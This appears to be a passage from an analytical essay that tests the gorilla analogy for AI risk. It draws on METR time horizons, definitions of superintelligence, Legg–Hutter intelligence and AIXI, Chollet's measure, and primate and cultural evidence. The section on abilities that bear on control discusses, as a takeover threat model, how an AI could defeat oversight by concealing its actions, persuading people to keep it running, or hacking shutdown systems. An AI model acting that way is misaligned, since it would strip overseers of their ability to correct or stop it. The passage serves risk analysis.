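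The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can also mean different increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

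The method is less reliable for the latest models. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. When a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its limit is. The collection had only 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of these and estimated the rest. The uncertainty was already large below 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally.

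METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the technology publication The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest measurement is about a working week, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is two and a half times the limit in METR's warning, but that warning applied to the older tasks, so it does not disqualify the new figure. However, the full title of the November update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

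### Defining superintelligence by comparison with people

The comparison with gorillas applies only to machines well above human level, and some researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to define how far above. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the median person as the benchmark for AGI and large groups of human experts for artificial superintelligence (ASI). They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. They relate both terms to the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of average performance across all computable tasks, but use the terms informally.

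They then say that an ASI would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand people working for ten years put in 200,000 years of skilled labour, which is comparable to the effort of an entire research field.

Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 because human performance is "a moving target". People with better technology, textbooks and education can do more, so a standard that included every future tool would keep rising. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. The 2010 cutoff and a ten-year time limit rule this out.

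They considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. This could be a much higher bar, since people can use AI to extend their own abilities. They kept the first definition partly because the name "human obsolescence" could be misunderstood. Even if people could add nothing to the machine's thinking, they would still have to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

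Fixing the technology at 2010 keeps the definition stable but makes it less useful for judging loss of control. People who try to contain a powerful system will have the tools of their own time, including other AI systems, so a machine could beat the experts of 2010 and still lose to a well-equipped group of people from its own time. A machine could also be dangerous without meeting the definition, for example if it were far better than people at breaking into computers but mediocre at chemistry.

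### The jagged profile in late 2026

Results from 2026 in mathematics and in ordinary office work show how uneven AI abilities are. Genewein and colleagues cite a proof in which OpenAI's AI showed that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down after a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI generated in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

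The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on office work that its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They had trouble picking out the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at one job, analysing a data centre.

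If "human level" were a single point, these results would place AI both far above it and below it. They are compatible because they compare AI with different people on different tasks. The Navier–Stokes proof answered a question that specialists had been unable to settle, while Epoch's standard was one competent employee who knows the organisation. The tasks also differ in how they are checked, since a computer can check a proof line by line, but a person has to judge whether a research report emphasises the right point.

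The difference between checkable work and judgement also appears in METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's explanation that developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics because a program can check the answers. This is harder for choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

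OpenAI has published measurements of the same unevenness in its own laboratory. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI followed it in November with a post subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI complete only 46 percent of the shorter research tasks that staff delegate to them, those that would take people two to four hours.

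*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this kind of data undermines the time-horizon chart. It found that, for the same models at 80 percent reliability, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Those numbers imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. If OpenAI's agents also finish 46 percent of the tasks that take people hours, the length of a real task is a poor guide to whether an agent will finish it.

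Naam makes a good case that benchmark horizons do not describe ordinary research work, and METR gives the same warning. His exact ratios deserve less weight. He extrapolated the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index instead of using METR's measurements, and staff may delegate some tasks that nobody could complete. Researchers inside a company also know their projects well, so they may get more done in an hour than METR's freelancers do. He had no comparable data from Anthropic.

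### The case for dropping human level

Some researchers conclude that AI research should stop using people as its reference point. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is not general. They say evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and people mistake these for the full range of possible tasks because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Yann LeCun, who compared AI safety to the gradual improvement of jet engines, is one of the four authors.

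Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. They say he is good at chess only by human standards. Computers play far better, and a program that beats him is not especially hard to write. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy to people but is hard for machines, so people's sense of difficulty also reflects what they evolved to do.

They argue from this that the usual definitions of AGI fail. A useful goal for the field has to be achievable, consistent and measurable. They say the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is inconsistent because it calls human abilities general when those abilities are not. Definitions that cover every computable task are consistent but not achievable, since a system with finite resources cannot be strong at every task.

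They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns a new task, not by how many tasks it has mastered. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system that covers unrelated tasks has to divide its capacity among them.

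Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no one has unlimited time or memory, and people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right about real people, but this is mostly an argument about the word "general". Their own definition mentions humans twice, once as the performance to exceed and once as the source of the gaps to fill. It also requires someone to decide which tasks are important. For some purposes, learning speed would be a better measure than a fixed list of tests, but readers would still need to know whose learning speed the machine's is being compared with.

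The gorilla comparison requires a human reference point. Magnus Carlsen will beat anyone who plays him, even if he is bad at chess in some absolute sense. Whether people keep control of the future likewise depends on how their abilities compare with those of the particular machines they face. Specialised machines would still be dangerous if one of their specialities were hacking.

### The abilities that bear on control

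A defender of the comparison can therefore accept that AI's abilities are uneven. People gained control over gorillas without ever surpassing them at climbing or lifting. Machines that remained worse than people at writing symphonies could still take control if they were better at whatever control depends on. The argument requires AI to surpass the people responsible for controlling it only in those abilities, which is a narrower claim than surpassing human level in every ability.

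To direct, correct or stop a system, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do about it, and have a way to act that the system cannot block. An AI could defeat them by concealing what it was doing, persuading someone to leave it running, or breaking into the computers they would use to shut it down. Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power, which includes hacking and military strategy, partly overlaps with these.

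The evidence about these abilities is uneven. Developers can check whether an attempt to break into a computer worked, so the training that has improved AI's coding and mathematics can improve its hacking too. Genewein and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw would let a program with limited permissions gain more control over the computer. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

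Much less is known about persuasion and concealment, which draw on social cognition, one of the faculties that Burnell and colleagues say lack good tests. Current models look weakest at judgement. OpenAI wrote in September that people there still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. This is somewhat reassuring, but a machine would not need good research judgement to break into a server. People could also hand over those decisions long before machines were good at making them.

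The protection offered by a machine's weak spots depends on what taking control would require. If one successful break-in were enough, only the machine's strongest ability would matter. A system that had to operate for months, obtain money and computers, and adapt as people responded would be limited by the weakest ability it needed. GPT-5's inability to store new long-term memories would have seriously handicapped it in such a long effort, although written notes can partly make up for this.

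Reliability also matters. A 50 percent chance of success is impressive in a research assistant but poor odds for a machine that people will shut down the first time they catch it. If b in METR's formula were 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would have a 99 percent horizon of about 24 minutes. METR does not report 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones. A machine that could fail unnoticed and try again would not need to be so reliable.

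The people trying to keep control of an AI would be security teams, company managers and government officials, working together and with AI systems of their own, rather than median adults or experts with the tools of 2010. They might also be tired, short of money or in a hurry to release a product. Finding out whether a machine exceeds them would require testing it against people who are actively trying to contain it. Neither a score across ten domains nor a time horizon measures this.

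## Formal measures of general intelligence

A ten-domain score or a time horizon depends on which tasks someone chose to include. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) avoids this choice by defining a measure that includes every task a computer could simulate. The paper compares definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, reduces them to the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns that statement into a formula.

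### The Legg–Hutter score

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing keys. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. People can therefore use rewards to give a goal to an agent that understands no language, much as a trainer uses treats with a dog.

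In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, guessing zero or two may be better, and an intelligent agent would notice this after some rounds and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job can be described in the same way. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward available in each environment at 1.

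There are infinitely many environments, so the measure cannot count them all equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, and they define simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a very short program can print it. An irregular string of the same length usually has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so a 5-bit environment has a weight of 1/32 and a 15-bit one has a weight of 1/32,768. The score is then:

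Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward stays within the cap.

The weights favour simple environments on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, but Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. People who answer 10 are choosing the simpler rule, and the weights ensure that agents who do the same are right on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the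 weights.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, but above zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low because it can only play chess. It ranks below a crude program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. An agent that plans two steps ahead ranks higher still, because it will give up a small reward now for a larger one on the next step.

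Legg and Hutter could not say where people would rank. They thought people would do well in very simple environments. But much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, and they suggested that some learning algorithms might do almost as well as people.

### AIXI, the highest scorer

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. AIXI starts by assuming that it could be in any computable environment, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments in which that observation was likely and lowers the probability of the others. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries something new whenever it expects the information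 to increase its total reward.

AIXI is best on average, but not in every environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player is answering yes, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The intelligent player is shot, even though yes was the better choice given what anyone could have known.

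No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program for an environment, a computer would have to try all the shorter programs, and some of those run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Even if a computer could find these programs, considering every possible future would take far too long.

The score has the same problem because it uses the same complexities, and nobody knows the exact score of a person, a gorilla or a language model. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by generating environments at random and testing an agent in each. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but warned that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

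### How the choice of weights can reverse a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The theory calls this choice the reference machine, and it can decide which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Suppose there are only three environments, with these weights and rewards:

| Environment | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
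| Maze | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Bargaining game | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125. Agent B scores 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.475, so A is ahead. These weights correspond to programs of one, two and three bits. In another language, the bargaining game might take one bit and the coin game three, which would swap their weights. A's score would then fall to 0.2125 and B's would rise to 0.5125, even though neither agent had changed.

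Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could shift, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. They had some grounds for this, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But the weights depend exponentially on complexity, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

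*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly the choice of reference machine can affect AIXI. The paper constructs reference machines that favour a chosen way of behaving, such as doing nothing. On such a machine, a very short program describes a world in which doing anything else leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI built on this machine assigns a high probability to that world, so it does nothing, provided that doing nothing brings some reward. It never discovers that the threat is false, because it would have to act to find out.

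Leike and Hutter could make AIXI score close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine by choosing a bad enough favoured behaviour. They could also choose a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Pure prediction is much less vulnerable to a bad choice of machine, because a forecaster sees the right answer whatever the forecast was, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

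A defender can reply that these machines are contrived and that nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt was to look for the machines that other machines can imitate most easily, but the calculation has no solution. Another option is to require a short translator to some standard machine, but choosing the standard raises the same problem.

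Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, so the weights given to environments affect how agents rank. For any agent, they could construct an environment that rewards it for acting as it does and gives a rival no reward from the moment the rival acts differently. No machine could therefore outperform people in every possible environment, just as people don't outperform gorillas in every possible environment. The gorilla argument depends on machines being better in environments like the actual world, which a single score across all environments cannot establish.

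### Chollet's measure of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that any measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that people can sensibly assess only the range that matters to them. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale for this reason. To show how specialised human abilities are, he says that people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but are worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

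He mainly objects to treating skill as evidence of intelligence. Developers can give a program skill by building in knowledge of a task or by supplying almost unlimited practice. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, non-champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

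Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, the contribution of each task is:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that comes neither from the starting system nor from the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. Chollet averages these contributions over the chosen tasks, weighted by how much people value skill at each.

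Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The quicker learner needs 0.3 units of experience and scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The slower one needs to see much of the information repeatedly, so it uses 1.8 units and scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25. Chollet would call the quicker learner four times as intelligent on this task, even though both are equally skilled.

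A giant look-up table would rank near the top on the Legg–Hutter score and near the bottom on Chollet's measure. Such a table could list what AIXI would do in every situation it could meet during its first million steps, then repeat one action after that. Leike and Hutter proved that a table like this can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score if it covers enough steps, because their version of the score gives very little weight to rewards in the distant future. The table scores about zero on Chollet's measure because its answers were there from the start, so it never learns or generalises.

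Nobody could build this table. With only ten possible observations per step, twenty steps would take about 100 billion billion entries. Legg and Hutter still wrote that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

Both sides make a valid point about control. A machine's abilities matter however it acquired them, but people can also change the situation, for example by repairing a security flaw or adopting a tactic the machine has never met. Chollet's measure is about how well a machine would cope with such changes, and OpenAI Five coped badly.

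Chollet also designed a series of tests, called ARC-AGI, that people find easy and that a system cannot pass by memorising answers. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored poorly even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the score tripled when the company let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long records of its play. With these changes, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

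Scores rose quickly after that. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September with the standard testing software, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the tests. By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent, though this took a special set-up, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The low score in July was therefore partly due to how the testers ran the model. A high score is also hard to interpret. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests like these may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Still, the results leave little support for the idea that current AI can only repeat what it has memorised.

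### Room above human level

Neither definition sets human intelligence as the upper limit. AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, and nothing in the formula makes the human score a natural limit. Chollet ties his measure to human tasks, but he sees no reason to assume that people learn them as efficiently as possible.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, conclude that machine intelligence lies on a continuum. They therefore see no need for an exact threshold for AGI or superintelligence, both of which they describe by comparison with people. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, partly because a program can run faster on better hardware and its owner can copy it together with everything it has learned.

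This supports a premise of the gorilla argument, because AI could not exceed humans if human intelligence were the highest possible. But AIXI requires unlimited computation, so its top ranking is little evidence of what engineers can build. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but that the brute-force versions require rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. They also suggest that training a large model to predict text roughly approximates how AIXI predicts. If so, current methods might reach superintelligence without meeting a theoretical barrier, though Genewein and colleagues call the arguments for this incomplete.

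They add that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and list six kinds of limit:

| Kind of limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light, erasing information without using energy, and unlimited memory or computing speed |
| Real time | Rushing experiments that no simulation can replace, such as those on living things or whole economies |
| Physical manipulation | Building things instantly or without materials and energy, and some arrangements of matter altogether |
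| Ignorance | Perfect prediction or control from incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements |
| Complexity theory | Fast, exact solutions to every problem that a computer can solve in principle |
| Logic | A general method for settling every mathematical question, or for telling whether any given program will stop |

The limit on prediction can be severe, even for a superintelligence. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise will extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

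The limits from complexity theory are less dependable. They often concern the hardest cases of a problem, and a good approximate answer may be much easier to find. Some are also conjectures, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Many computer scientists assumed it was true for decades, but in 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced what Genewein and colleagues call "candidate refutations" of it.

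Humans are subject to all of these limits too, so the limits alone do not protect people. The speed of light limits humans as much as gorillas, for example, but it does not protect gorillas from humans. The limits on experiments and building are more useful for keeping control, because a machine that needed new factories would have to wait for them, and people might notice and intervene in the meantime. A machine that needed only to copy itself to other computers would hardly have to wait. Genewein and colleagues concede that the list does not settle whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as curing ageing.

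### From a score to power

The Legg–Hutter score measures each agent separately. To compare two agents, a tester would run each through the same environments and see which earned more reward on average. The score does not measure which agent would get its way if both were in the same world. With the original weights, Agent A has the higher score, but it earns only 0.1 in the bargaining game, where B earns 0.6. A's higher score is therefore little reason to expect it to get the better of B in a negotiation.

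The score also has no separate term for resources or starting position. The formula treats any money, allies or computers an agent starts with as features of the environment, and averaging over environments then hides how much they mattered. Other formal models separate intelligence from knowledge and from access, meaning the actions open to a system.

Reward also doesn't measure power, since an agent can collect the full reward in the coin game without any influence over who tosses the coins. Legg and Hutter assume that the agent cannot set its own reward, because otherwise the perfect agent would give itself the maximum. That assumption excludes a machine that gains control over the people or equipment that reward it.

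A defender of the comparison can reply that the sum covers every computable environment, including markets, negotiations and wars. If a computer could in principle simulate people, some of these environments contain people, including people who are trying to switch the agent off. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that the full range of computable tasks covers cooperation. On this view, the measure already includes opponents and resources, and an agent with a very high score would have to be good at dealing with them.

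The reply works best for AIXI itself. AIXI learns from whatever it observes, so it would not be helpless merely because its environment contained people. However, it cannot model an environment containing another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this limitation.

The reply is much weaker for any machine that people could build. A world with even a few realistic people in it would take a long program to describe. If the program took just 1,000 bits, that world's weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, so an agent could fail there completely and its score would barely change. The many worlds like this count for more together, but a high total score still does not show how an agent would do in any particular one.

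Competitive environments include some in which the agent starts with no chance of winning. In some of these, an opponent switches the agent off on the fifth step whatever it does, and after that AIXI earns no more than a random agent. The real world lies somewhere between such an environment and one in which the most intelligent agent always wins. To find out where, researchers have to look at actual contests between animals, between people, and between people and machines.

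## Why humans control the fate of other animals

The gorilla comparison assumes that people control the fate of other animals because people are more intelligent. Individual intelligence is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, we would expect people to outperform apes at most kinds of thinking from an early age, and more intelligent animals to generally control less intelligent ones, but the evidence supports neither expectation well.

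### Children and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) asked whether people are better than apes at thinking in general or have a particular talent for learning from others. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not yet learned to read or gone to school. Each participant spent three to five hours with a human tester over several days.

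Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward while the tester moved the containers. Others were social, such as copying a solution the tester had demonstrated. If people simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on both kinds of task.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
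| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward as containers change places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Locating a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Overall, the children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, and they were far worse at using a stick. Their biggest lead was in copying. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people evolved special skills for learning what their group already knows, and that most other distinctively human abilities develop from these. But the children also did better on the three causal tasks that did not involve using a tool, so the researchers allowed that humans might instead specialize in understanding hidden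 causes, including other people's intentions.

The testers were human, which might have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant effect of this kind, and that the children were shyer than the apes. The children's age, two and a half, is a bigger limitation. Adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and the experiment cannot show how much of that later lead comes from teaching and how much from brain growth after that age.

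The tests also separate other species poorly. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons scored largely like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) reported on eight hand-raised ravens given adapted versions of the tasks. By four months old, the ravens performed much like adult apes on everything except the spatial tasks. Either the tests miss important differences between these animals, or monkeys, ravens and apes are about equally clever. Either way, the scores are a poor guide to which animals have power over others.

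### The chimpanzee who remembered numerals

Russell repeated a popular claim when he told Kevin Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. The claim comes mainly from tests of a young chimpanzee named Ayumu. In 2007 the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed Ayumu five numerals scattered across a touch screen. After 210 milliseconds, white squares covered the numerals, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. He succeeded about 79 percent of the time, and none of nine people came close. Matsuzawa speculated that humans had traded this kind of memory for language and other higher functions, according to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*.

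But Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the people had not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, reports that the psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students to do better than Ayumu.

In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan turned the task into an online game that about 170 people played. With five numerals, 66 players came within 5 percent of Ayumu's score, although the game was somewhat easier than his task because its numerals always ran from 1 without gaps. With nine numerals, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts. Researchers have reported that chimpanzees get eight numerals right 80 percent of the time, so Roberts and Quillinan think chimpanzees are still ahead.

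Other tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, mostly favour people. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews the experiments and estimates that chimpanzees can hold about two items, the same as children of four or five, while human adults can hold about seven. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports better results from a task in which chimpanzees had to avoid boxes they had already searched. The best performers remembered at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

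Adult humans therefore probably have an individual advantage over chimpanzees, and Read and colleagues think this advantage made complex technology possible. But even if the chimpanzee Ayumu is better than every human at remembering numerals, that ability has given chimpanzees no power over people.

### Knowledge that builds up

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson attribute human success to cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that build up over generations because people learn from one another. On their account, people copy useful techniques even without understanding why they work, and occasionally someone improves one. After enough generations, a group has methods that none of its members could have invented alone.

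A toy calculation shows how much copying matters. Suppose one person in a thousand invents a lasting improvement during their lifetime. Without copying, each improvement is lost when its inventor dies, but if everyone copies, a population of 1,000 gains one improvement per generation. Suppose each generation also forgets 1 percent of what it inherited. The stock then grows until gains and losses balance, at 100 improvements. A population of 100 equally clever people would reach only 10.

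In this model, a small group that loses contact with everyone else slowly loses technology. According to a contributor to the forum thread *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, Henrich describes isolated populations that lost the ability to make complex things such as boats. Henrich also thinks culture changed human bodies, because cooking and grinding food allowed smaller stomachs and larger brains, which could learn more culture.

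One of his cases is the Burke and Wills expedition. In 1861 Robert O'Hara Burke, William John Wills and John King were running out of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the local Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha ate fish and made flour from nardoo, a fern with hard spore cases. They shared some of this food with the explorers, who later found the plant and began grinding it themselves. They ate plenty of nardoo but kept getting weaker.

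Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that seem to have made it safe, including rinsing the flour with water, and the explorers apparently skipped some of the steps. Burke and Wills died within about two months of reaching the creek. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September.

The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha. They had eaten the finished food but could not work out the method from it in time. Nobody could see the enzyme, and the Yandruwandha did not need to know about it as long as each generation prepared the flour as its parents had. The case is good evidence that intelligence without inherited knowledge can fail badly. But both groups were human, so it does not show that chimpanzees could have built up the same knowledge.

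In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) put more weight on language, especially written language, which lets people who never meet add to the same body of knowledge. They think many animals have the other ingredients of human achievement to some degree, including invention and complex inference.

### Modern brains and late dominance

David Chapman argues in his book *Better without AI*, quoted in the forum thread, that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says important technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture and not through any increase in innate intelligence. If innate intelligence were enough to make humans dominant, they should have become dominant soon after they evolved.

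Skulls from Morocco show that people had brains about as large as ours some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. The brain's present rounded shape developed later than its size, perhaps within the last 100,000 years.

People were already deciding the fate of other animals tens of thousands of years ago. Australia lost most of its largest animals by roughly 40,000 years ago, after people had arrived. North America lost around 70 percent of its genera of large mammals, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, near the end of the last ice age. The climate was also changing, and researchers still disagree about how much hunting contributed to the extinctions.

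Polynesian settlers arrived in New Zealand around 1300 and found nine species of moa, flightless birds of which some weighed over 200 kilograms. All nine were extinct within about two centuries, and no major change in climate explains their loss. The settlers had no metal tools or writing. No chimpanzee population is known to have caused comparable extinctions.

Chapman therefore dates the start of human power too late, probably by tens of thousands of years. A weaker version of his objection still holds, because even the Australian extinctions came more than 200,000 years after brains reached their modern size. The hunters also depended on culture. The people who hunted the moa to extinction had reached New Zealand in ocean-going canoes, which no one person could have invented from scratch.

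These hunters probably didn't intend to wipe out whole species, and they may not have noticed until it was too late. They could destroy the animals but had little control over the result. This fits the gorilla comparison, in which the stronger party can destroy the weaker one through carelessness.

### Elephants, cats and emus

Critics of the comparison point out that among other animals, the more intelligent species rarely controls what happens to the less intelligent one. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths and may destroy some moths' habitat by knocking down trees, but they cannot set out to remove moths from a forest or protect them there. Another example, from the forum thread, is that leopards often kill the chimpanzees they live alongside. Like Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice, these cases count against any general rule that more intelligent animals control less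 intelligent ones.

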